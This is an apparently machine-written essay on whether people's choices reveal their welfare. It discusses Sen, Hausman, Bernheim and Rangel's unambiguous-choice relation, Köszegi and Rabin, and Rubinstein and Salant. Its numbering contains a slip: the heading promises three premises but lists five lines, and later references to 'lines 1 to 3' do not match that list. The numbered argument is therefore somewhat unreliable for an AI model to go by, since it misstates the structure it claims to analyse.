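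The proof uses only what people prefer and what they can afford. It shows that no other division would satisfy everyone's preferences at least as well and someone's better. To conclude that "nobody can be made better off without making somebody else worse off", an economist also has to assume that people are better off with what they prefer.

Without that assumption, the theorem can hold even when everybody could be better off. Suppose a man owns a bottle of a useless supplement, which he thinks prevents colds, and his neighbour owns a warm scarf. She would rather have the bottle because she likes the glass. If the bottle costs more than the scarf, she cannot afford to swap, and he doesn't want to. The outcome is efficient in terms of their preferences, but a swap would give her a bottle she would enjoy and him a scarf that would keep him warm.

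*Revealed Meta-Preferences* (Silva-Leander, 2011) describes revealed preference as the theory that connects prices and quantities with ethical ideas such as utility and efficiency. The connection also matters for measuring national income, where the economist Martin Ravallion has called market prices "defensible weights" on quantities. If a loaf of bread costs £2 and a cheese £4, a shopper who can buy small amounts of each will adjust her basket until a little more cheese is worth twice as much bread to her. A statistician who counts a cheese as two loaves is therefore using the shopper's own rate of exchange. The further claim that the cheese also does her twice as much good needs the same assumption as the theorem.

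### Three premises that would make the step valid

The argument becomes valid with three more premises:

1. She chose x when she could have had y.
2. She was aiming at her own good, so she chose whichever option she judged better for her.
3. She knew the relevant facts about both.
4. When she knows the relevant facts, she judges correctly which option is better for her.
5. So x is better for her than y.

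This version omits the word "prefers", so its conclusion can't depend on confusing two meanings of that word. It rests on three premises, about her aims, her knowledge and her judgement, and any one of them can be false while the other two are true.

A nurse volunteers to work on Christmas Day so that a colleague can be at home with his children. She knows exactly what the shift will be like, and she is a good judge of her own interests. She also knows that she would have a better day at home. Inferring from her choice that working is better for her is a mistake only because it assumes she was aiming at her own welfare.

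A man moves to the country for his health and drinks from his own well, unaware that the water contains arsenic. He is trying to do what is good for him, and he would stop at once if he saw a laboratory report on the water.

Failures of judgement are harder to isolate because they can look like missing information. Suppose a woman takes a job that pays £8,000 more and adds two hours of driving to her day. She wants the best life she can get, and she has seen the contract. She also knows how the driving will feel, because she did the same drive for years in an earlier job and remembers it well. But when she decides, she thinks a great deal about the money and very little about the traffic, and within a month she regrets the choice. Since she already knew what the drive was like, her mistake was in judging how much it mattered.

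To call it "too little", though, an economist needs a standard of what is good for her that does not come from her own choices. *Behavioral welfare economics* gives a more serious case, in which people die early or fall badly ill and get nothing in return that could make up for it on any plausible account of welfare. Missing information or biased thinking may explain their choices. But the disagreement may instead be philosophical, about what makes a life good, and more information about the choosers would not settle it.

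None of the three premises is necessary for the conclusion to be true. The nurse might enjoy Christmas on the ward, and the commuter might meet her future husband at a petrol station. Without the premises, though, the economist has no argument that the chosen option was the better one.

Even together, the three don't cover options that the chooser did not choose for herself. Suppose a collector knocks on a door, and the householder gives £5 because refusing would make her feel guilty. Once he had asked, giving was better for her than refusing. It doesn't follow that she would be better off if the government took £5 from her for the same charity, or even that she was glad he called. Bernheim, Kim and Taubinsky (2024) studied this problem in a laboratory experiment on redistributing money and in surveys about consequential economic decisions. They found that methods based on revealed preference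 mismeasure welfare when the act of choosing brings guilt, pride or anxiety, because what people prefer then depends on which options they face. Asking people how happy or satisfied they were did not fully capture their welfare either.

### Sen on prisoners and commitment

Sen was the most persistent critic of the premise about aims. In *Behaviour and the Concept of Preference* (1973), he argued that people can act on a ranking that is not their own and may have good reason to. His main example was the Prisoner's Dilemma in its original setting, where the police question two prisoners separately and each can confess or stay silent. The table gives illustrative prison sentences in years, with the first prisoner's sentence first.

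| | Second stays silent | Second confesses |
|---|---|---|
| **First stays silent** | 2, 2 | 10, 0 |
| **First confesses** | 0, 10 | 6, 6 |

If each prisoner cares only about his own sentence, he does better by confessing, whatever his partner does, just as Adam did better by playing Hawk in Binmore's version. So both confess, and each serves six years.

Suppose that each prisoner acts as if he wanted the shortest combined sentence. His silence cuts the total from 10 years to 4 if his partner stays silent, and from 12 to 10 if his partner confesses. So both stay silent and serve two years each. By their own preferences, which they ignored, they have done better than if both had confessed. Peacock also stresses this point in *Conclusion*, a chapter on Sen's critique of self-interest. Sen, quoted by Silva-Leander, says that such people behave "as if they are maximizing a different welfare function"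 from their own.

An observer who knew that each man expected the other to stay silent would conclude that each prefers two years in prison to going free. If what a person prefers is better for him, then two years in prison would be better for each man than none, which is absurd. Mutual silence was good for both of them, but given his partner's silence, each man would have been better off confessing.

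The record of the prisoners' choices is the same whether or not they had selfish reasons for staying silent, such as fear of what the other would do to an informer. Some real prisoners surely have such reasons, but an economist who uses them to explain the silence is adding a fact about motive to the record. Sen wrote in the 1973 paper that the rationale of the revealed preference approach lies in its "assumption of revelation". If choices need not reveal how the chooser ranks the outcomes for herself, they lose their use in welfare economics.

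Four years later Sen named this motive *commitment* and distinguished it from *sympathy*. A person acts from sympathy if other people's suffering makes her own life worse, and from commitment if it doesn't but she thinks it wrong and is ready to do something about it. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) quotes his example of torture. One person feels sick when she learns that a government tortures its prisoners. Another feels no worse but is just as ready to help stop it. If both give £50 to a campaign, their bank statements show the same payment, but the first may be buying some relief for herself, while the second may simply be £50 poorer.

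Sympathy is compatible with the premise that people aim at their own good, because the sympathiser's good partly depends on what happens to others. Commitment conflicts with that premise because, as Sen wrote, it "drives a wedge between personal choice and personal welfare". He thought much of traditional economic theory relied on the two being the same.

Peacock (2019) argues in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy* that sympathy and commitment differ in the person's reason for acting, not in how much welfare she expects from it. Commitment therefore need not involve a sacrifice. A committed donor to a campaign might make friends at its meetings and end up happier than before. Her choice would still be poor evidence that giving was better for her, since she would have given even if it had made her worse off. A choice is good evidence of the chooser's welfare only if she would probably have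 chosen differently had the option been worse for her.

Sen's "rational fool" is someone who cannot draw these distinctions. As Lehtinen (2013) summarises the complaint in *Preferences as total subjective comparative evaluations*, economists give a person a single ranking and expect it to reflect her interests, represent her welfare, express her view of what ought to be done, and describe what she actually does. Sen credited John Harsanyi with an advance for giving people two rankings, one ethical and one subjective. Sen suggested that people also rank their rankings, as when a smoker wishes she didn't want to smoke.

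Silva-Leander models this formally with two rankings, one by the person's own utility and one by principles the person shares with a group. If people take x and leave y, the economist can conclude that they favour x on at least one ranking, but not which one. The economist can also conclude that they don't favour y on either, but this depends on the assumption that people whose rankings conflict will take both options. That assumption fails for the nurse, who could not both work on Christmas Day and stay at home. When people have to pick one option, they may take x even if y is better for them, so nothing about their welfare follows from the choice alone.

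### Hausman's dissent

Hausman agrees that the nurse's choice was not better for her, but he thinks Sen explains this wrongly. Sen holds that a commitment can lead someone to choose against her preferences. But preferences in Hausman's sense are total, so they already include commitments. On his account, the nurse prefers to work on Christmas Day even though that option is not best for her.

Hausman argues that preferring one thing to another neither entails nor follows from believing it to be better for oneself. Abigail, for example, may want the Republicans to win a Senate majority while rightly thinking that it will make no difference to her own interests, or even that a Democratic majority would suit them better. The axioms of preference allow this. Hausman points out that a person who consistently sought pain and suffering for herself could satisfy the axioms as easily as a person who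 looked after her own interests.

Sen and Hausman disagree about an incident on an aeroplane. Sen lowers his window shade, although he would like to look out, so that the passenger beside him can play a silly computer game. Sen regards this as a choice against his own preference. Hausman replies that lowering the shade is what Sen most prefers, given that he accepts the rules of courtesy.

Lehtinen finds this unconvincing, since it isn't very plausible that Sen preferred the shade down, and Sen was not mistaken about his own options. He also suggests how Sen could resist Hausman's argument that game theorists cannot predict how people will play unless preferences and beliefs determine choice. Lehtinen points out that theorists always need a solution concept as well, meaning a rule for which moves the players will make given their payoffs. Commitment could be part of that rule, and the silent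 prisoners would then be choosing against their preferences after all. But he admits that such a rule would be hard to write down, and he sides with Hausman on game theory.

Whether Sen or Hausman is right makes little difference to the inference to welfare. On Sen's account the argument fails between lines 1 and 2, because the choice does not reveal the preference, and on Hausman's it fails between lines 2 and 3, because the preference is not about the chooser's own good. Either way, Sen loses the view from the window. Hausman's account has the practical advantage of using "prefers" in the same sense in both prediction and policy. An economist who follows it can forecast that the nurse will volunteer again without being tempted to add that it will do her good.

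### Welfare defined as choice

Gul and Pesendorfer would answer that none of this applies to economics as economists practise it. In *The Case for Mindless Economics* (2005) they argue that economists *define* welfare by choice, so saying that a policy raises a person's welfare means that she would choose it over the alternative. They don't claim that she will be happier, a position summed up in the title of a later paper, *Welfare Without Happiness* (2007). They compare trying to improve people's goals to a therapist's work, and they don't think economists should do it.

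They also treat such statements as part of explaining how institutions work. If everyone affected by an institution would choose some other arrangement, an economist should ask why the institution survives, and may find an obstacle she had overlooked. Welfare analysis of this kind doesn't need a theory of the good life.

This removes the equivocation. The argument is now valid because its conclusion, line 3, only restates line 1. That is a problem for anyone who wants to use the conclusion to establish something more.

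Suppose that 1,000 people each buy a bottle of a worthless tonic for £10 and would have paid up to £15. By the usual calculation, banning the tonic would reduce their welfare by £5,000, the difference between what they would have paid and what they did pay. If "welfare" is defined by choice, this means only that they would together have paid another £5,000 rather than go without. A minister deciding on the ban already knows that people want the tonic. She wants to know whether they would be worse off without it, which the £5,000 doesn't measure.

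The claim that markets are efficient changes in the same way. It now means that no feasible alternative exists that some people would choose and nobody would reject. This might explain why a proposed reform cannot win everyone's agreement. But it isn't a reason to leave the market alone without an explanation of why it matters that people get what they would choose. If the explanation is that getting it is good for them, the argument needs the three premises again.

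Gul and Pesendorfer accept most of this, since they do not think the purpose of welfare analysis is to advise ministers. The definition causes trouble mainly when others use it. A newspaper reader who learns that a ban "reduces welfare by £5,000" will assume that somebody is worse off, and will be misled by a statement that was true as its author meant it.

### Respecting choice without claiming that it is best

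Another reason to let people have what they would choose is that adults may have a right to run their own lives, even badly. A government that respects this right will let a man spend his savings on a boat he will hardly use. It need not believe the boat is good for him, so it doesn't need any of the three premises.

A related argument for letting people choose for themselves is that, even if they often misjudge their own good, officials may misjudge it more often, since officials know less about each person and have interests of their own. This is a modest claim about welfare. It requires only that people do better on the whole when they choose for themselves than when someone else chooses for them.

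Together these are probably the best reasons economists have for going by what people choose. Many who say that the chosen option is better for the chooser may really mean that it is not their business to overrule her. *Behavioral welfare economics* takes an intermediate position. It adopts a working presumption in favour of people's choices but leaves room for intervention when they lack information or are biased. Evidence about welfare can also rebut the presumption.

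But respect for choice supports much less than economists usually want from the argument. It is a reason not to interfere with the man who buys a boat, though not a reason to buy boats for other men who resemble him, because giving someone what we predict he would choose is not the same as letting him choose. Nor does it help much in judging a new road that benefits thousands of drivers but forces twenty families from their homes. The families did not choose the road, and showing that the drivers gain enough to compensate them does not respect their choices if no one pays the compensation. To weigh the drivers' gains against the families' losses, a government needs to know how much the road would raise or lower each person's welfare.

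Respecting a person's choice also has no bearing on whether it was good for them. A friend can correctly tell the man that buying the boat is a mistake while accepting that he is entitled to buy it.

### Choices as evidence

Daniel Hausman and Michael McPherson take a position between identifying welfare with preference and abandoning the inference from choice to welfare. They argue that a person's preferences can be good evidence of what would make her better off, even though satisfying them is not what makes her better off. How good the evidence is depends on how far she is concerned with her own interests, well informed and a competent judge, so the three premises become conditions that hold to different degrees in different settings. A shopper who has bought the same two brands of coffee for years probably meets them well enough, while a patient choosing between unfamiliar treatments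 may not. One advantage of this view is that economists need not decide what welfare consists of. Whether it is happiness, health or something else, an informed person who wants it for herself will tend to choose options that provide it. The drawback is that someone has to check the conditions case by case, which takes more evidence than a record of choices.

In *What Do You Think Would Make You Happier?*, Benjamin, Heffetz and colleagues (2012) tested part of this by asking people which of two options they would choose and which they thought would give them greater wellbeing. They surveyed 2,699 people: 1,066 patients in a doctor's waiting room in Denver, a nationally representative sample of 1,000 American adults, and 633 students at Cornell University. They used 13 scenarios across the surveys. One was a choice between a job that pays $80,000 a year and allows about 7.5 hours of sleep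 a night, and a job that pays $140,000 but has unusual hours and allows about 6.

On average the two answers agreed 83 per cent of the time, and the disagreements tended to go in one direction. The table shows the percentages for the choice between sleep and income, among people who answered both questions. It leaves out the 8 per cent of students who expected no difference in their happiness.

| Greater wellbeing expected from | Option chosen | Denver patients | National sample | Students |
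|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sleep | Sleep | 58 | 74 | 29 |
| Income | Income | 29 | 18 | 46 |
| Sleep | Income | 12 | 7 | 23 |
| Income | Sleep | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Nearly everyone whose answers conflicted chose the higher income while expecting more sleep to make them happier. If carelessness alone explained the conflicts, about as many people should have done the opposite. The same tilt towards money appeared in all seven scenarios that offered more of it in exchange for something else, such as time, friends or a shorter commute.

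Agreement between choice and expected happiness was lowest for important decisions. The researchers had asked students about the main decisions in their lives and built four scenarios from the answers. In one, students chose between following their interests and a more practical career. Only 62 per cent chose the path they expected to make them happier, and 35 per cent chose the practical career although they expected to be happier following their interests. When the choice was between an apple and an orange, only 5 per cent of the answers conflicted, and the conflicts showed no consistent direction.

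The students also rated the options on 11 other aspects of life. Expected happiness was by far the best single predictor of choice. Alone, it explained 38 per cent of the variation in choices within scenarios, while the other 11 aspects together explained 21 per cent and all 12 explained 41 per cent. But sense of purpose, control over one's life, family happiness and social status each predicted choice even among students who expected the same happiness, as we would expect if people care about these things for their own sake.

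Benjamin and colleagues tested several more mundane explanations for the gap between choice and expected wellbeing. The average gap was still 7.4 percentage points, down from 10.8, when they asked each question of different people. They surveyed 230 of the students twice to estimate the random error in the results, and the main findings held. Only 7 per cent of students said any conflict between their answers was a mistake, although 23 per cent thought they would regret it. In 28 per cent of cases, people said they would choose one option but would want themselves to choose the other, which suggests a self-control problem. Leaving those cases out did not change the main conclusions.

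Nobody in the study had to take the job or give up the sleep, so participants were only predicting what they would choose. They were also predicting their wellbeing, and people who forecast their own happiness badly could give matching answers and still be wrong about both. The study therefore gives evidence about what people aim at, but hardly any about whether they know the facts or judge well.

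The 83 per cent also can't be read as the share of people who pursue their own wellbeing, because someone who cares about money for its own sake will give matching answers whenever the better-paid option is also the one she expects to enjoy more. To detect her, a researcher has to find a level of pay at which she would choose one option but expect to enjoy the other more. Some Denver patients saw the same scenario with three different incomes. Among those who answered consistently as the income rose, 22 per cent gave conflicting answers for at least one amount, compared with an average of 12 per cent for any single amount. Across all the scenarios, most people's answers conflicted at least once.

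The implications of these conflicts for welfare depend on how welfare is defined, and Benjamin and colleagues do not take a side. They note that psychologists often equate welfare with the happiness people experience. On that view, the student who takes the practical career is choosing something worse for herself. Economists more often define welfare by choice, in which case the survey question about happiness does not fully measure welfare. Purpose and control may also be part of a good life in themselves, in which case some of the students chose well but did not count those benefits as happiness.

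In one of their pilot questions, students compared a world in which women have gained political and economic freedoms with one in which they have not. Some students chose the world with the freedoms although they expected to be happier without them. Significantly more did this than chose the world without the freedoms although they expected to be happier with them. It would be strange to conclude that the first group chose against their own good merely because they expected to be less happy, or to treat their choice as proof that they didn't.

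## Measuring welfare when choices conflict or are mistaken

A person trying to do well for herself may still choose differently when the same options are presented in a different way. In 1990, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler reported an experiment in which some students chose between a coffee mug and various sums of money. The experimenters gave other students a mug and asked whether they would sell it back for each of those sums. The choosers valued the mug at a median of $3.12 and the sellers at a median of $7.12, although both groups could leave with either the mug or the money.

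Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, think it would be very hard to defend the wording as a good reason to value a mug twice as highly. But this doesn't show whether the sellers valued the mug too highly or the choosers valued it too little. If a typical student would take $5 over the mug under one wording and keep the mug under the other, no single ranking fits both choices, so the inference from choice to welfare fails at its first step.

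When a person's choices conflict or are mistaken, some economists measure her welfare using only the comparisons on which her choices agree. Others try to work out what she mistakenly believed, or how circumstances distorted her choices while her underlying ranking stayed the same.

### Keeping only unambiguous choices

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008) distinguish the options on a menu from ancillary conditions, which are features of the occasion that may affect what a person picks but that a planner choosing on her behalf would treat as irrelevant. Examples are the order in which a waiter lists the dishes, which option is the default, and when she decides.

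Let C(M, d) be the set of options a person is willing to pick from menu M under ancillary condition d. Then x is *unambiguously chosen* over y, written x P* y, if she is never willing to pick y when x is available. Formally, y is not in C(M, d) for any menu M that contains both and any condition d.

Suppose a canteen serves cake, fruit and rice pudding, and a woman's choices depend on whether the cake or the fruit is at the front of the counter.

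| Menu | Picks when cake is in front | Picks when fruit is in front |
|---|---|---|
| Cake, fruit | Cake | Fruit |
| Cake, pudding | Cake | Cake |
| Fruit, pudding | Fruit | Fruit |
| All three | Cake | Fruit |

Suppose a diner never picks pudding when cake or fruit is available, so P* ranks both above pudding. She sometimes picks cake over fruit and sometimes the reverse, so P* doesn't rank those two. An economist who uses P* can say that she is better off if her pudding is replaced with cake or fruit, but not whether she is better or worse off if her cake is replaced with fruit.

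Options that P* leaves unranked need not be equally good. If cake and fruit were equally good for her, cake with a 10p voucher would be better than fruit. But she may well choose the fruit over the cake and voucher when the fruit is in front, and then P* leaves that pair unranked too.

The relation P* can never form a cycle. Suppose a woman unambiguously chose A over B, B over C, and C over A, and then had to choose from all three. She couldn't pick B, because A is available. She couldn't pick C, because B is available, and she couldn't pick A, because C is. But she has to pick something (taking nothing would count as another option), so there can be no such cycle. The proof requires records of choices from larger menus as well as pairs. Choices from pairs alone can form a cycle, as when she picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. If she also picks A from all three, the cycle disappears.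 A is then above B, and B is above C, but A and C are unranked because she has picked each when the other was available.

As this example shows, P* may not be transitive. Bernheim and Rangel argue that it doesn't have to be. If P* has no cycles, every finite menu contains at least one option that no other option beats, and a planner who follows P* can't return to the starting point through a series of supposed improvements.

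They also prove that P* ranks as many pairs as any criterion can without overruling a choice. If another criterion ranks x above y and P* does not, then the person picked y on some occasion when x was available. The other criterion therefore implies that she could have done better.

### Where the criterion is too cautious, and where it is not cautious enough

An economist still has to decide which features of a choice belong to the option and which are ancillary conditions, or circumstances in which the choice is made. Bernheim and Rangel suggest imagining that a planner chooses instead of the individual. A red car is still red when the planner picks it, so colour belongs to the option. But "chosen by me a day in advance" changes its meaning when the planner chooses, so the timing of the choice is an ancillary condition. Bernheim and Rangel accept that other economists may classify features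 differently.

P* can fail to rank two options even when observers could easily tell which one a person prefers. Sen's polite guest takes a pear when the tray holds one apple, and an apple when it holds two. Because he has picked each kind of fruit when the other was available, P* leaves them unranked. Yet he would prefer an apple, and a host who handed him one would make him better off.

More data can only make the ranking less complete. If the woman in the canteen picks cake over pudding a thousand times but once, when tired, points at pudding by mistake, P* no longer ranks cake above pudding. The two mug medians came from different students, but if we treat them as one student's for illustration, P* ranks the mug above any sum below $3.12 and below any sum above $7.12. It leaves the $4 range in between undecided.

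How much this matters depends on how often real choices conflict. In *Predictive Power in Behavioral Welfare Economics*, Bouacida and Martin apply two criteria that need no model of the chooser's mind to standard laboratory and field data sets, and find that the criteria typically leave little ambiguity about what should be selected from each menu. Bernheim and Rangel also prove that as a person's choices approach those of a utility maximiser, P* approaches the ordinary revealed preference ranking. Even a criterion this cautious therefore seems to give an answer fairly often.

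But a clear answer can still be wrong, because people can consistently choose what is bad for them. Rubinstein and Salant (2008), in *Some Thoughts on the Principle of Revealed Preference*, imagine a man who always chooses the option that makes him least happy, perhaps because of a mental disorder or a bad rule of thumb. P* therefore ranks all his options in the reverse order of how happy they make him.

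### Discarding suspect choices

Bernheim and Rangel allow an economist to exclude some choices. Since x P* y requires that y is never chosen when x is available, excluding choices can add rankings but cannot remove any. If the economist ignores every occasion when the fruit was in front, cake ranks above fruit, and if she instead ignores those when the cake was in front, the ranking is reversed.

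The woman's choices give no reason to prefer either of these. Swapping the words "cake" and "fruit" throughout the table, and then swapping the two columns, leaves the table unchanged. Any rule that uses only these choices must therefore treat the two dishes alike, so it cannot rank one above the other. An economist who wants a ranking needs other evidence about the occasions.

Bernheim and Rangel explain that when a person's choices change over time, we can't resolve the conflict by asking the person which choice should count. Suppose that on Monday a man chooses to go running on Tuesday, and on Tuesday he chooses to stay in bed. For his answer to matter, he must give it before Tuesday's decision, when the cold and the dark are still a day away, so he will naturally side with Monday's choice. Relying on that answer assumes that people judge better in advance than in the moment, which is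 the question we were trying to settle. His answer is also just one more choice, and giving it special authority would need a further justification.

Counting choices is no better a way to decide which of them reflects a person's welfare. A man may plan on Wednesday, Thursday, Friday and so on to go for a run, and choose to stay in bed only on the day itself, so that his plans to run outnumber his refusals. But an economist could produce any majority she liked by dividing the week into more or fewer occasions. A person may also understand her options best under conditions that rarely occur.

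Bernheim and Rangel propose discarding a choice if the person misunderstood the options. The person may have overlooked an option, forgotten a fact about it, or forecast its consequences badly. Suppose a man chooses x when the options are described aloud, and y when part of the description is in writing. If the room was too dark to read in, or the man is blind, most people would go by x. Evidence that he could not see the text, rather than another choice, settles the conflict. Bernheim and Rangel would also accept evidence from brain scans, a simple test of what he knew, or his own statement that he had misread something.

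Another of their examples is an American visitor to Britain who knows that cars there drive on the left, but looks left before stepping into the road and is hit by a car coming from the right. Nobody concludes that he wanted to be hit, because he waits when he pays attention to the traffic.

Taxes that shops leave off the price tag raise the same issue, and Bernheim and Rangel mention that Chetty, Looney and Kroft used elements of the framework in their work on salience and taxation. Suppose a shopper buys shampoo with a $5 tag and pays 40 cents in tax at the till, but leaves it on the shelf when the tag says $5.40 with tax included. The shampoo costs the same both times, so her choices conflict. The receipt would not show whether she knew the tax when she chose, but someone could ask her in the aisle. If she cannot say what the tax is, the first choice is suspect, and she is better off without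 the shampoo. If she can, she didn't misunderstand the price, and the conflict remains.

This test for suspect choices is deliberately narrow, so that economists cannot dismiss every choice they disapprove of, but it therefore misses some mistakes. It misses the mistake of the commuter who took a better-paid job and underestimated the burden of driving, because she had all the facts and remembered them. It may not cover the canteen case either, since customers can see the fruit behind the cake. Ferreira, in *Which choices merit deference*, contrasts the view that only choices that stay the same across contexts are reliable evidence of welfare with the view that only choices made after rational deliberation are. The second view is more informative about such cases, but it requires an observer to find out how each choice was made.

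### Inferring mistaken beliefs from bets

Köszegi and Rabin (2008), in *Revealed Mistakes and Revealed Preferences*, want to learn from mistaken choices rather than discard them. A person who acts on a false belief is still trying to get something she wants, so if an economist can find out what she believed, her choice is evidence of what she wanted.

A person's bets can reveal a false belief. Suppose a fair coin has just come up heads six times, and a woman can bet on the next flip. If she bets on tails and tails comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.45. If she bets on heads and heads comes up, she wins $1 with probability 0.55. Let p be the probability she assigns to tails. She then believes that betting on tails gives her a 0.45p chance of winning and betting on heads gives her a 0.55(1 − p) chance, so tails is the better bet only if p is greater than 0.55. If she wants the best chance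 of winning and bets on tails, she must be overestimating the chance of tails, which is 0.5.

A series of such bets can show exactly what probability, p, she assigns to tails. For each number r between 0 and 1, she chooses between winning the dollar with probability 1 − r if tails comes up and winning it with probability r if heads comes up. The first bet is better for her if p(1 − r) > (1 − p)r, which simplifies to p > r. As r rises, she therefore switches from the first bet to the second at r = p.

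Köszegi and Rabin imagine Fiona, who bets on coin flips and commits the gambler's fallacy, thinking that tails is "due" after a run of heads. The points at which she switches between bets imply that she puts the chance of tails at 0.5 before she has seen any flips, 0.55 after six heads, and 0.45 after six tails. Once the economist knows her beliefs, he can use her choices between other gambles to infer how much she values different sums of money, which in this example is the square root of each sum.

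The last step is to work out what she would have chosen with correct beliefs. Suppose that after six heads she can choose gamble P, which pays $9 on heads and $16 on tails, or gamble Q, which pays $16 on heads and $10 on tails. The table gives the average of the square roots of the payoffs, weighted by the probability of each result.

| Chance of tails | Value of P | Value of Q |
|---|---|---|
| 0.55, as Fiona believes | 3.55 | 3.54 |
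| 0.5, as it really is | 3.50 | 3.58 |

Fiona takes P, but by her own valuation of money she would have done better with Q. The economist overrules her choice but keeps her values, because the square roots are inferred from her behaviour and only the probability comes from outside it. This method no longer assumes that she knew the relevant facts, but it still assumes that she was aiming at her own good.

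People can also be wrong about what they themselves will want. Köszegi and Rabin would test this by offering a person a small payment if she later chooses the option she predicted. Someone who predicts that she will exercise but then always watches television loses the payment because she misjudged herself. They also discuss *projection bias*, in which people underestimate how much their wants will change when their condition changes. Read and van Leeuwen's 1998 field experiment, described by Infante and colleagues, fits this pattern. Workers chose a free snack to be delivered a week later, some just after lunch and others late in the afternoon, when they were probably hungrier. For the same delivery time, those who chose late in the afternoon were more likely to pick an unhealthy snack, such as a Mars bar instead of an apple.

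Köszegi and Rabin correct for projection bias by assuming that people judge food accurately for the state they are in now, so their choices show what food is worth to them at their current level of hunger. To compare that worth between states, the economist needs something whose value doesn't depend on hunger, such as retirement savings. If a man would give up £6 of savings for a main course instead of a starter when hungry, and £1 when full, the main course does him more good when he is hungry, though the meals he orders in advance might not reflect that difference.

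### A taste for the apparent mistake

Fiona's choices are consistent with her knowing that the coin is fair and simply enjoying winning on tails after a run of heads. In that case she made no mistake, and P was better for her. Köszegi and Rabin admit that an economist can always explain the bets in this way, but they think that such preferences would be "wacky" and that an economist who assumes them learns less. Suppose that after six heads Fiona prefers to get blueberries on tails and huckleberries on heads, and that after six tails she prefers the reverse. If she commits the gambler's fallacy, we can infer that she likes blueberries more, but if she has special tastes about runs of coin flips, we can't infer which berry she likes more.

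They reply to critics that the standard theory needs untestable assumptions too. In their extreme example, a person always chooses cake over a painful death. She might still be happier if someone imposed the death on her rather than the cake, provided that she dislikes death only when she has an alternative. No possible record of choices could refute this, because offering her a choice between the two impositions would give her an alternative. Economists reject it as absurd, which is a judgement about people rather than an observation of what they choose.

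*Behavioral welfare economics*, Bernheim's 2008 lecture, gives an example in which guilt comes from the act of choosing. A man always splits a cash prize equally with a partner, though he might be happier if somebody else gave him the whole prize. If an experimenter lets him hand the decision to somebody who will give him everything, he is responsible for that choice too, and he may refuse. So even his choice about who decides cannot show which outcome would be better for him.

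So the economist always has to assume something, and some assumptions are safer than others. For the coin the assumption is very good, since few people care which side wins them a dollar. It is less secure for small investors. Odean and Barber documented that small investors lose much of their return to the costs of frequent trading. These investors may overrate the shares they buy, or they may enjoy trading and be willing to pay for it. Köszegi and Rabin suggest asking them to bet on whether those shares will beat the others. But an investor whose savings are in the market needs money more when the market falls, so his bets would partly reflect that need.

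Sometimes a person has clearly made a mistake, but it is unclear which one. Köszegi and Rabin describe a pregnant woman who predicts that she will give birth without anaesthetic and would commit herself to this now if she could. During labour she asks for the anaesthetic. Her later choice is the better guide to her welfare if she had failed to imagine the pain, but her earlier choice is better if she lacked the self-control to carry out a plan that she still valued. Both explanations fit her choices, yet they imply opposite advice for doctors. Köszegi and Rabin hope that further predictions will distinguish between the explanations, as they might if, for example, women who had given birth before predicted their choices more accurately.

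### One stable ranking behind several observed ones

In *Eliciting Welfare Preferences from Behavioural Data Sets*, Rubinstein and Salant (2012) consider a person who ranks the same options differently on different days. They assume that she has one underlying ranking that reflects her welfare and that some mental process distorts it. The economist first proposes a process, then lists, for each possible underlying ranking, all the rankings she might display. Any underlying ranking whose list includes every ranking she displayed is a candidate for her welfare ranking. If there are no candidates, the data refute the proposed process.

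In their first example, a man chooses from menus drawn from a, b and c, which he always sees in alphabetical order. He chooses as if he ranked them c, a, b on Mondays and a, c, b on Fridays. P* ranks both a and c above b but doesn't rank a against c.

Rubinstein and Salant propose that he is *satisficing*, meaning he takes the first option that is good enough, or the best one if none is. His standard may vary from day to day. On Mondays he passes over a and takes c, so c is good enough that day and a is not, which means c is better than a. He also takes a over b on Mondays. Since a is not good enough, he would have taken b if it were, so neither is good enough and a is the better of the two. On Fridays his standard is lower, both a and c meet it, and he takes a because he sees it first. The only underlying ranking that fits is c, a, b, from best to worst.

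The data could have contradicted the satisficing proposal, and they do rule out one version of it, in which he takes the last option when nothing is good enough instead of going back for the best. Under that version, he would take b over a on Mondays, which he doesn't do.

Under another process, a person's reported ranking can differ from her underlying ranking only by a swap of two adjacent options. A voter might rank three parties Left, Centre, Right on one occasion and Centre, Right, Left on another. Only the underlying ranking Centre, Left, Right could produce both reports, although she never reported it.

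A model of the distortion can even reverse a comparison on which all the person's choices agree. Suppose that someone ranks four options, from best to worst, as c, b, a, d on one occasion and d, b, a, c on another. Both rankings place b above a, so b P* a. Now suppose that when she reverses two options that are far apart, she also reverses everything between them. Her two rankings disagree about c and d, so one of them must reverse that pair. Rubinstein and Salant show that a and b must lie between c and d in her underlying ranking, so the same report also reverses a and b. Since that report places b above a, a is actually better than b.

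This clever example should worry anyone who thinks that agreement among a person's choices is enough to show what makes them better off. But its conclusion depends on the assumption about large mistakes, for which it gives no evidence. If that assumption is false, the model gives the wrong answer rather than P*. When several processes fit the data, Rubinstein and Salant keep every underlying ranking that any of those processes allows, which may leave the economist with as much ambiguity as P* did.

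Information about the circumstances can narrow this down. In another of their examples, advertisements multiply an option's appeal, so a person picks the option with the higher product of utility and number of advertisements seen. If she picks b after seeing twice as many advertisements for a as for b, then b is worth more than twice as much to her as a. If she picks a, we can infer only that a is worth more than half as much to her as b. The calculation requires a count of the advertisements, which an ordinary record of menus and choices doesn't include.

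### The rational agent inside the person

Infante and colleagues object to this approach, which they call *preference purification*, after a phrase of Hausman's. Economists who use it treat choices that vary with irrelevant details as mistakes, and try to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without those mistakes. According to Infante and colleagues, the approach treats a person as a perfectly rational agent inside a faulty psychological shell. Economists use psychology to explain the shell, but they assume that the agent inside has complete and consistent preferences.

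To test this assumption, they imagine Joe, a cafeteria customer who takes whichever is in front, the cake or the fruit. Then they imagine SuperReasoner, who is exactly like Joe except that he has unlimited intelligence, memory, attention, information and self-control. He knows precisely what the fruit would do for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. They ask whether his choice would still depend on the display.

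SuperReasoner, a version of Joe who makes no reasoning errors, might still choose between cake and fruit according to which is displayed in front. Knowing how healthy the fruit is and how pleasant the cake is doesn't determine how much health is worth how much pleasure. If SuperReasoner has no conclusive reason to favour either, he still feels Joe's inclination towards whatever is in front, and following it breaks no rule of good reasoning. Removing every error from Joe's thinking would then leave his choices as dependent on the display as before. If rationality required a fixed preference between cake and fruit, SuperReasoner would have to invent one, and it would not be a preference that anyone could discover in Joe.

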